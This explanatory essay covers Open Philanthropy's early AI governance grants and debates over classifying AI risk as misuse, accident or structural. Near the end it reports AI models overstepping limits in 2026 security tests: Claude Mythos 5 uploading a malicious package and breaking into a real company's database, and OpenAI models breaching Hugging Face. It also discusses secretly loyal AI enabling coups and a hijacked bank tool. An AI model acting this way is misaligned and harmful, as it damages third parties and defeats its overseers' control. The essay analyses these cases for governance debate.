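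Caution was easier to justify in 2016, when Open Philanthropy knew few people who could do good policy work and the systems it worried about did not exist. By 2020 it had been funding such people for several years, and it could have asked more of them to turn their research into draft policies without campaigning for those policies. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance only after ChatGPT made AI a subject of public debate.

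## Which governance and strategy grants followed, up to 2020?

Between 2015 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made 37 grants that it hoped would at least partly improve AI governance. Muehlhauser listed them in a footnote to his 2020 Open Philanthropy post and guessed roughly what share of each paid for governance work. He put 22 grants at over 90%, four between 35% and 90%, and 11 under 35%. The lowest group includes grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also worked on pandemics, and to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on many global problems.

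The table gives yearly totals for 28 of the 37 grants. It leaves out the three grants to 80,000 Hours and six grants from 2020: two to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, and one each to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the World Economic Forum, the consultancy RHGM and the researcher Andrew Lohn. It counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, even if the money was meant to last several years.

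| Year | Grants counted | Total | Part of the total from grants over 90% governance | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 of 1 | $1.2 million | $0 | Future of Life Institute, $1.2 million |
| 2016 | 4 of 4 | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | Robin Hanson, $0.3 million |
| 2017 | 6 of 6 | $34.2 million | $2.1 million | OpenAI, $30 million |
| 2018 | 6 of 7 | $13.8 million | $1.2 million | Future of Humanity Institute, $12.3 million |
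| 2019 | 1 of 2 | $55.0 million | $55.0 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million |
| 2020 | 10 of 17 | $4.9 million | $2.4 million | Future of Humanity Institute, $1.6 million |
| All years | 28 of 37 | $109.7 million | $61.0 million | |

The 2020 total assumes that two Oxford entries on Muehlhauser's list are the $1,586,224 and $939,263 grants that Open Philanthropy made to the Future of Humanity Institute for research scholars and doctoral students.

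One grant, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, accounts for half of the total and about 90% of the money in the narrower column. The grant to OpenAI makes up another 27% of the total. The remaining 26 grants came to about $25 million, half of which went to the Future of Humanity Institute in a single award.

Muehlhauser's percentages imply that between $65 million and $95 million of the $110 million went to governance. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the OpenAI grant, because he put its governance share anywhere from 35% to 90%. He wrote that annual spending varied greatly, depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they found.

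### Experiments in 2016 and 2017

Apart from the grant to OpenAI, the early grants were small, and several paid for one or two people to study a question that few others were working on. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $277,435, including a later top-up, to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He planned to spend three years studying a scenario in which human-level AI emerges from the steady accumulation of software tools and no single group, company or state controls it. This scenario was nearly the opposite of Bostrom's singleton. Hanson hoped to write a book on what such a world would be like during and after the transition.

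Staff did not think this was necessarily the most likely future, but they wanted more scenarios analysed carefully, and Hanson would have turned to other research without the grant. Their main worry was that the scenario might turn out to be very unlikely in a way they could have foreseen, for instance because advanced AI was very different from other software. That worry was reasonable, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, not collections of tools that programmers built piece by piece. The other half of Hanson's scenario has held up better, as several companies in more than one country now have powerful systems.

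Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) describes a $199,000 grant to an organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online. The grant funded preliminary work on policy questions, led by Peter Eckersley, whom staff had consulted during the 2015 investigation. Staff spoke to him and his colleague Jeremy Gillula in May 2016, while looking for ways to support work on AI policy and strategy. They discussed computer security and international governance (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The grant was therefore closer to misuse and conflict than to accidents, though its stated purpose was broad.

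AI Impacts, a small research group, studied what human-level AI might do and when it might arrive. It received $32,000 in December 2016, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support*, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy added $100,000 over two years. Both grants supported work on strategic questions in general rather than on one kind of risk. The group became best known for surveying AI researchers and later ran the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

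Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes the largest of these experiments, a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 to support work by two professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. They planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops on governing advanced AI. The grant was meant to bring legal scholars into a field that, as Dewey had said, did not yet have an academic home. Like the grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, it was not aimed specifically at misuse, racing or accidents.

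Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, had a much more specific audience. He wanted military and intelligence officials to think more about accidents. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so that he could finish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to these officials. The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report on how to manage the risk of losing control of advanced technology. A year later Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 so that he could take the report's ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad.

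Danzig argued in the report that superior technology does not by itself make a country secure, because it does not prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects. These effects come from a whole system and cannot be found in any one part of it. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. An arms race is also an emergent effect in this sense, since each country may have good reasons for every weapon it builds.

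Of these five projects, Danzig's has the clearest record of influence. In the 2020 post, Muehlhauser gave examples of work that he suspected had improved the chances of a good outcome from transformative AI. They include Danzig's report but nothing by Hanson, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, AI Impacts or the UCLA professors. The list was not complete, and Muehlhauser thought that even the work he named had probably helped only a very small amount. But a funder who practices hits-based giving expects most experiments to have little visible effect.

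### How Dafoe's group became GovAI

Another small grant from 2017 led to a lasting institution. Open Philanthropy made two gifts totalling $299,320 to support Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied the global politics of AI. The money paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and helped him work for a year at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

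In late 2017 the institute launched a Governance of AI Program, co-directed by Dafoe and Bostrom. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford a further $429,770 for Dafoe's research. It also supported the programme through larger grants to the institute. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* explains that a 2017 general support grant of about $2 million had paid for part of the programme. One of the main purposes of the $12.3 million awarded in 2018 was to help it attract and keep staff. Dafoe's group therefore received more than the total of his own grants.

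The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $450,000 to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. That December Open Philanthropy gave it $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field.

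In *AI Governance*, a research agenda he first drafted in July 2017, Dafoe (2018) had already set out what such people might work on. He asked readers to imagine an AI laboratory that expects, within six to 24 months, to develop superhuman abilities in strategically important areas, which might include persuasion, cyber operations or AI research itself. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

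He divided the research into three clusters:

- **The technical landscape:** what AI might become able to do, how to measure and forecast its progress, and how difficult it will be to make it safe.
- **AI politics:** how AI could affect inequality, surveillance and forms of government, how states and companies might compete over it, and how they could avoid or end a race.
- **Ideal governance:** which values and institutions people would choose for the transition to advanced AI if they could design them.

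The agenda also describes four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian governments almost impossible to remove. Great powers could go to war, either because one feared falling behind or because a crisis moved too fast for people to manage. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals did not fully match human values, which Dafoe thought much more likely if developers were racing each other. Even if the world avoided all three, competition could slowly force everyone to give up what they cared about to keep their wealth and power.

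The first three of these resemble dangers in Karnofsky's and Dewey's accounts. The two groups worked closely together. In the agenda, Dafoe thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for their help, and credited Dewey with suggesting how to state the danger from competition. This danger does not fit well under misuse or accidents. For example, every company might replace its managers with AI because rivals that do so earn more, and people might gradually lose any say in how the economy works. Nobody would have misused AI, and every system would have done what its owner wanted. Dafoe and his colleague Remco Zwetsloot soon criticised the division between misuse and accidents for overlooking such harms.

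Dafoe wrote that good institutions could radically reduce and perhaps eliminate the risks, and that without them it might take a "technical miracle" to get through the transition safely. He did not yet know what those institutions should look like, which is one reason he left so many questions for others to answer.

### OpenAI and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give one AI developer, OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board of directors and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

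Staff cared more about this partnership than about what the money would buy. They thought any organisation at the front of AI research would be essential to making safety a respectable subject, and would help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close. They believed only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risks. Influence over OpenAI could then be worth more than many ordinary research grants.

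OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. Its staff had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely. They thought wide distribution might be a good way to reduce the risks, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure, to prevent both misuse and accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though they expected some to appear later.

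They also disclosed several personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not remove the conflict of interest. Staff had relied largely on their technical advisers to judge which organisations were leading the field, and two of those advisers worked for the grant recipient. OpenAI's later success showed that this judgement was good, but it is harder to know whether more independent advisers would have recommended the same grant, or the same amount.

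Critics say Open Philanthropy contributed to the race it was worried about. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Given its other donors' pledges, OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without another $10 million a year. Without the grant, it would most likely have had to raise its next round of money sooner. Critics can reply that a laboratory with less money runs fewer experiments and may have to accept worse terms from investors, which could have slowed OpenAI down.

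The defence makes a convincing case that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but a weaker one that the grant did not speed up its work. If the money made little difference to OpenAI, the grant's benefits have to come almost entirely from Karnofsky's seat on the board. Open Philanthropy had said as much at the time. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, it risked making one team slightly faster in return for a chance to persuade that team to choose a higher level of safety.

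Little is publicly known about whether Karnofsky succeeded, partly because directors cannot freely discuss what happens on a board. Open Philanthropy's staff had planned to review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years, when they would assess whether it had led to concrete changes at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and she gave up her seat. The episode suggests that a board seat at a successful AI company gives less control than its formal powers imply.

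### A report on malicious use

OpenAI and several other grantees also worked together on misuse. In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as lead authors. They considered how, within about five years, criminals could automate cyberattacks and fraudulent emails, attackers could use drones or make self-driving cars crash, and governments could use AI for surveillance and propaganda. Among other things, they advised AI researchers to consider, before publishing their work, how others might misuse it.

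Besides the two universities, the cover names five organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security appear on Muehlhauser's list, but the Cambridge centre does not. Eckersley and Dafoe were among the authors, as were Toner, who was then at Open Philanthropy, and its advisers Amodei and Steinhardt.

The overlap shows how few people were working on the misuse of AI, and how many of them Open Philanthropy already knew. Steinhardt and Eckersley had both discussed AI and computer security with its staff in 2015. The overlap does not mean that Open Philanthropy paid for the report. Its grant to the Center for a New American Security, for example, was for Danzig, who was not an author.

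The 2018 report was also more practical than Karnofsky's account of misuse, which had not specified the dangerous technologies. It described attacks that people could carry out with existing AI or with systems likely to exist soon, so readers could start on defences. Most of these attacks would not be global catastrophes, so the report did not settle the size of the danger that worried Karnofsky.

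### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy made by far its largest governance grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes an award of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank to advise the US government on technology and security, starting with AI. CSET's director was Jason Matheny, who had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His founding team included Toner and William Hannas, formerly a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA.

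Staff expected governments to become more involved with AI as it improved, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could foresee. They therefore wanted officials to have good advisers before the important decisions arrived. Drawing on Danzig's argument in *Technology Roulette*, they also thought American security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which could make both accidents and arms races more likely. The dangers they mentioned included a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a country attacks because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy had spent about $660,000 to spread Danzig's argument, which then became part of the case for spending more than 80 times as much.

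The grant was surprisingly large after so much caution about governance, partly because a new centre needed a long commitment to hire good people. Staff also thought that Matheny uniquely combined experience in government with concern about the risks of new technology, and that they would not see a better opportunity for some time. They were unsure whether particular policies would help or harm, so it also helped that CSET would advise officials on many decisions instead of campaigning for one law.

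They admitted that useful advice might not yet be possible, that CSET could prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI, and that any new organisation would face problems they had not foreseen. They also said they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left, which he did in early 2021 for a post in the White House. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38,920,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. This brought the total to almost $102 million. After Matheny became president of RAND, Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million for him to spend at his discretion.

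CSET's researchers studied subjects including the AI workforce, China's AI industry and the supply of advanced chips. Muehlhauser named Saif Khan's analysis of the chip industry among his examples of useful governance work. Khan showed how heavily China depended on a few foreign makers of the machines that produce advanced chips, and argued that the United States and its allies should restrict sales of those machines. He later worked on technology policy in the White House. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of both advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. CSET therefore plausibly helped to shape the controls, although officials had other advisers and had long wanted to keep ahead of China.

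If CSET did influence these controls, it may have intensified the competition that Open Philanthropy had hoped to moderate. A think tank that regularly compares America's AI industry with China's gives officials more reasons to see AI as a contest. The Chinese government can also see from chip controls that the United States means to stay ahead, which may make it more determined to catch up. Open Philanthropy's staff did not mention this possibility among their published reservations, even though concern about arms races was one of their reasons for making the grant.

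A reasonable reply is that officials in Washington were already worried about China and would have acted on worse information without CSET. Chip controls that lengthen a country's lead could also give its developers time for precautions. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity can cancel the benefit of a larger lead. Chip controls probably increase both the lead and the enmity, and the model cannot show which effect is larger in reality. This illustrates Muehlhauser's difficulty in knowing whether a policy would help or harm, and it arose in work that Open Philanthropy had funded partly because it was research and not advocacy.

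### The split between alignment and governance

In 2015 Open Philanthropy had no clear boundary between technical and governance grants, and several people shared the work for the next few years. Toner investigated the grants to UCLA and Danzig before approval, Beckstead handled Dafoe's grant at Oxford, and Dewey handled the second grant to AI Impacts. Muehlhauser investigated the grant to CSET and at least four of the grants made in 2020. By then he led a separate programme on AI governance, and the other half of the work was technical research on AI alignment.

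The division followed the two fields that Dewey had wanted to build in 2017. It made sense for an organisation that had to choose between applications, because someone who can judge a machine learning professor's proposal may know little about the Pentagon. But it sorted grants by kind of work rather than kind of risk, and many governance grants were about accidents.

Several of the 2020 grants concerned assurance, meaning ways to be confident that a system will behave safely. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30,751 for Lohn's research on the state of assurance methods. It also paid the consultancy WestExec $540,000 for a report on how the Defense Department could better test deep learning systems, and funded the report's distribution. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation received $67,000 to plan projects on accidents in the context of technological competition, according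 to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. This grant concerned the danger Karnofsky described in his 2016 sentence on racing.

Other grants paid for research, scholarships and seminars. The economist Neil Thompson at MIT received $550,688 to study how algorithms, computing power and costs were changing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)*. Open Philanthropy spent $593,540 on scholarships for people preparing for careers in AI policy. It also gave the Center for a New American Security $24,350 for planning, then $116,744 for Paul Scharre's work on AI and security. The Wilson Center received $400,000 in 2018 for seminars on AI policy. Open Philanthropy staff hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help identify influential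 experts, according to the explanation reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*.

Muehlhauser's 2020 post also gives an example of why governance and accidents are hard to separate. He imagined the United States and Russia automating important parts of their nuclear command systems, which caused a nuclear war nobody intended. The systems could be quite limited and still do as much damage as a far more advanced AI. Engineers might prevent such an accident by making the systems more reliable, but governments could also prevent it by deciding not to automate those parts of nuclear command.

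Karnofsky had treated misuse as a separate category in 2016, but Open Philanthropy did not set up a programme for it. None of the grants described here was mainly intended to keep powerful AI away from terrorists or would-be dictators, although CSET, GovAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation could all study the problem.

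## Does the division between misuse and accident hold up?

The division covers many harms but not all, because AI can make the world more dangerous even if every system works properly and nobody means any harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this criticism in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), and later writers on AI risk kept returning to their version of it.

They were writing about the whole field, where they thought the division had become the usual approach, and did not mention Karnofsky. But they were part of the field that Open Philanthropy was helping to build, and it supported the places where they worked. Both belonged to the governance centre at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Zwetsloot also had a post at Georgetown University, the home of CSET. They also thanked OpenAI for institutional support.

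### The last step before a harm

After a disaster, an investigator who thinks only of misuse and accidents will ask who abused the AI system or what made it go wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the abuse or fault is often only the last step in a long chain of causes. Governments that look only at this step will restrict dangerous technology, punish offenders and tell engineers to be careful, but they may miss earlier chances to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives.

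They suggested asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person or company had behaved differently. If so, the usual categories of misuse and accident are adequate. If the danger would have been about the same, the incentives matter more than the individual. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

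Their historical example was the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause and widen the war. The trains worked as intended, but the timetables for moving troops interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even if they only wanted to defend themselves. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

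Zwetsloot and Dafoe then separated two directions of influence. One is that AI can change the circumstances in which people make decisions. In their example of nuclear deterrence, AI exposes a country's hidden weapons, and the war that follows might not involve any AI. They accepted that nobody yet knew how plausible this scenario was. Similarly, if AI helps computer attackers more than defenders, governments may feel they have to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins.

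Circumstances can also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

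This is the strongest of the three cases because the pressure is documented. Better engineers might have helped, but others under the same pressure might have made the same choice. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority can do this between countries, which is why Fearon's commitment problem is so hard to solve. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could have serious accidents, but he expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed.

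### How far the criticism applies to Karnofsky

Karnofsky's 2016 post already contained some of this. His sentence on racing describes competition leading to weaker precautions, as in the Uber case. His third category, "other risks", covered harm from the widespread use of AI, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add. An Open Philanthropy page that referred readers to Karnofsky's post listed "harmful societal effects" beside misuse and accidents, in a sentence about risks that could plausibly become global catastrophes.

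The criticism is right about how Karnofsky used the third category, because he judged all of it by one of its milder examples. He gave the category less attention partly because he expected such harms to develop gradually and to be less extreme. That was reasonable for job losses, his main example. But a nuclear crisis that began because one government feared for its submarines could develop in hours and would be a global catastrophe.

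By 2017 Dewey had corrected much of this by including conflict between states among his strategic risks. But he put a government that deliberately abuses its power in the same class as an arms race that no government wants. Stronger courts and legislatures might prevent the abuse, but they could not end the arms race, because a country that restrained itself would still face rivals that did not. Karnofsky's separate category for misuse was clearer on this point than Dewey's replacement.

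Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended bringing in social scientists and historians, many of whom study how wars and other bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them. They also wanted more work on international agreements, and cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The missile treaty is a less encouraging precedent, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

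### Accidents and negligence

The AI safety researcher David Krueger made a different objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, even if they should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that a supervillain caused it. He thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

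Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded like the excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He still thought "structural" often described reality better, because people who hear "accident" may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

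Shah was right that people can be to blame for an "accident". Another participant, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that President Carter appointed a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also found the distinction useful for beginners, who tend to assume that anyone worried about AI killing people is worried about someone using AI to commit murder. But he agreed with Krueger that misuse and accidents do not cover everything. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI on both sides and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call either country a bad actor, and both AI systems might have done what their generals wanted.

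Lawyers have a finer scale for what people knew and wanted, which came up in discussions of this question:

- **Intent:** someone wants the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** someone knows the harm will be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** someone knows there is a chance of harm and goes ahead.
- **Negligence:** someone should have known there was a chance of harm.
- **Accident:** nobody could have been expected to know.

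Karnofsky's accident risks could fall anywhere below intent on this scale. A developer who skips precautions to win a race may well be reckless, while one whose system passes every test and then fails may be blameless. Karnofsky didn't intend his category to assign blame, but a regulator deciding whom to punish would need the finer scale.

### Is "structural" a separate kind of risk?

Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, and recommended an online primer on the idea. The primer, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns against that sort of estimate. If structure is a perspective, one can apply it to any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. In a later comment,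 the main author even doubted that the abstraction was worth having, since things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to whole societies, nevertheless has a separate type for harm that no particular institution is mainly responsible for. In one of its invented stories, employers use a public algorithm to predict which job applicants will be arrested. The people it flags cannot find work, some steal to get by, and their arrests strengthen the algorithm's predictions about others like them, though no employer or programmer planned this.

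Both views are partly right. The words "misuse" and "accident" combine two questions, and separating them makes the disagreement easier to resolve. The first is whether anybody intended the harm, and the second is whether the AI system did what its operators wanted. In a simple case of misuse, the answer to both is yes, and in a simple accident, the answer to both is no. But an AI system can obey its owner and still, along with thousands of others, contribute to harm that nobody intended. Such harm fits neither category, though this gap is much smaller than the term "structural risk" suggests.

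The answers can also differ the other way. A would-be dictator might try to take over the world with an AI that turns out to have its own goals. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted this as an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference if he cannot get the AI to carry them out.

### A coup with obedient AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, described how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a country. Coup plotters have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might secretly make widely used AI systems loyal to himself. Or the leaders of one company might keep the most capable AI for themselves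 and use it to plan a takeover.

This is misuse in Karnofsky's sense, though he was vague about how it would happen and mostly imagined AI speeding up the invention of some other powerful technology. In this scenario, the AI itself replaces the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Research that makes AI more obedient would not prevent such a coup, and could make it easier.

Secret loyalties are harder to classify as misuse or accident. Suppose an army buys an AI system that follows orders until a former executive of the company that made it tells it to arrest the government. This is misuse because the executive intended it, but for the army operating the system, it is a failure. Inspectors looking for the hidden loyalty would need many of the same methods as researchers looking for hidden goals that nobody put there. Misuse and accident can also combine, because plotters who give AI enough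 power to take over a country, with few people left to check it, may be unable to take that power back.

### Losing influence without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) describes a catastrophe that fits neither category, and contrasts it with deliberate misuse and a sudden takeover by misaligned AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Someone can buy coffee because she has money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

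If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Workers would lose their incomes, and with them their influence over what companies produce. A state that collected most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop. People might remain rich for a while, through investments or government payments, while making a smaller and smaller share of decisions. In the worst case, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

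This could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues thought that aligning individual systems would not be enough. Dafoe had briefly described a similar danger in his 2018 research agenda. In Karnofsky's post, it again fits best under "other risks". But Kulveit and colleagues challenged his assumption that gradual change would give society opportunities to respond, since people would be losing the power to respond by voting, striking and boycotting.

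Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes the withdrawals that ruin it. The mere prospect of powerful AI could therefore set off organised resistance. This gives some support to Karnofsky's belief that society would respond, but Jedlička thought the response might itself include major social conflict.

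Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered "Not necessarily". They showed how humanity could lose control without misuse or malfunction, but did not show that this was likely. Their scenario also suggests that rating each risk on several separate scales is better than putting it in a single category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this, with scales that include intent and the number of agents involved. On those scales, gradual loss of control is unintentional and involves many agents.

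### Security tests that reached real companies

Several failures at AI companies in 2026 look like accidents in Karnofsky's sense. Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve secret information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

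Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

Nobody at Anthropic wanted this, so it was an accident rather than misuse, even though the testers had told the model to attack something. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted these statements too much. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that this was misalignment.

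The word "accident" fits both explanations, but they call for different fixes. Anthropic believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would not have made the models less reckless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that misconfiguration cannot explain, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model again took unauthorised actions.

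A similar failure at OpenAI raises Krueger's question about negligence. Two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to complete security tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had evidence of trouble in advance. That evidence makes it harder to argue that nobody could have known, but whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what the signs showed and what staff did about them.

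Anthropic also wrote that alignment and security have to mature faster than AI's capabilities, and gave this as one reason to support a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such an approach is a structural response to an accident, though proposing it does not prove that competition caused the incidents.

Anthropic still reports misuse separately from accidents. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers outsiders who tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other harmful purposes. The separation is practical, because a company can ban a fraudster's account but has to retrain or restrain a model that takes reckless actions.

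### A hijacked AI tool

Deliberate harm can also involve an AI system that belongs to the victim. For example, thieves could hijack an AI tool used by a bank's staff and make it approve transfers to the thieves' accounts.

The tool does what the thieves want, but it fails the bank because it serves people it was supposed to keep out. Karnofsky would call the theft misuse, but that term is misleading if it leads people to consider only punishing offenders or denying them powerful AI. The thieves may live in a country that will not extradite them, and they do not need an advanced system of their own. The bank could protect itself better by making its tool harder to hijack. The Future of Life Institute had invited research on that problem in 2015.

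### The lists in use today

Governments and companies still use versions of the 2016 categories, but they did not necessarily get them from Open Philanthropy, since Bostrom and OpenAI's founders had drawn the same distinction earlier. *TASRA* also cites a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which covers dangers that arise intentionally, by mistake or from an AI system's environment.

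Three recent lists show how much the categories have changed. Experts from many countries produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in 2025, with Shah as lead author and Dafoe among the many co-authors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

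| Karnofsky, 2016 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risks | Malicious use | Misuse | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Accident risks | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Misalignment; mistakes | Loss of control |
| Other risks | Systemic risks, including effects on jobs and human autonomy | Structural risks | No specific heading |

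Misuse is the category that has changed least. Google DeepMind splits accidents into mistakes, where the AI system causes harm without realising it, and misalignment, where it knowingly does something its developers would not want. Anthropic's security incidents would be mistakes under its July explanation, but its later explanation makes at least the Mythos 5 incident look more like misalignment. Karnofsky's single category covers both, so he would have classified the incident the same way under either explanation.

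The EU code mostly sorts risks by the kind of damage. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without knowing who will ask for it, so this arrangement suits rules that companies have to apply before releasing a model. The code calls all four of its dangers "systemic risks", while the international report uses that term only for broader effects on society. Someone who compares the two documents by their headings could easily think the term means the same thing in both.

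The third category has grown most in prominence since 2016. Karnofsky used it for the remaining risks, and it now has its own heading in two of the three lists. Google DeepMind's paper still concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which its technical methods can address more directly. None of the lists has a separate heading for AI races or war between states. Both could fall under Google DeepMind's structural risks, but they have no obvious place in the other two lists.

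## How far does today's funding go back to the 2016 framing?

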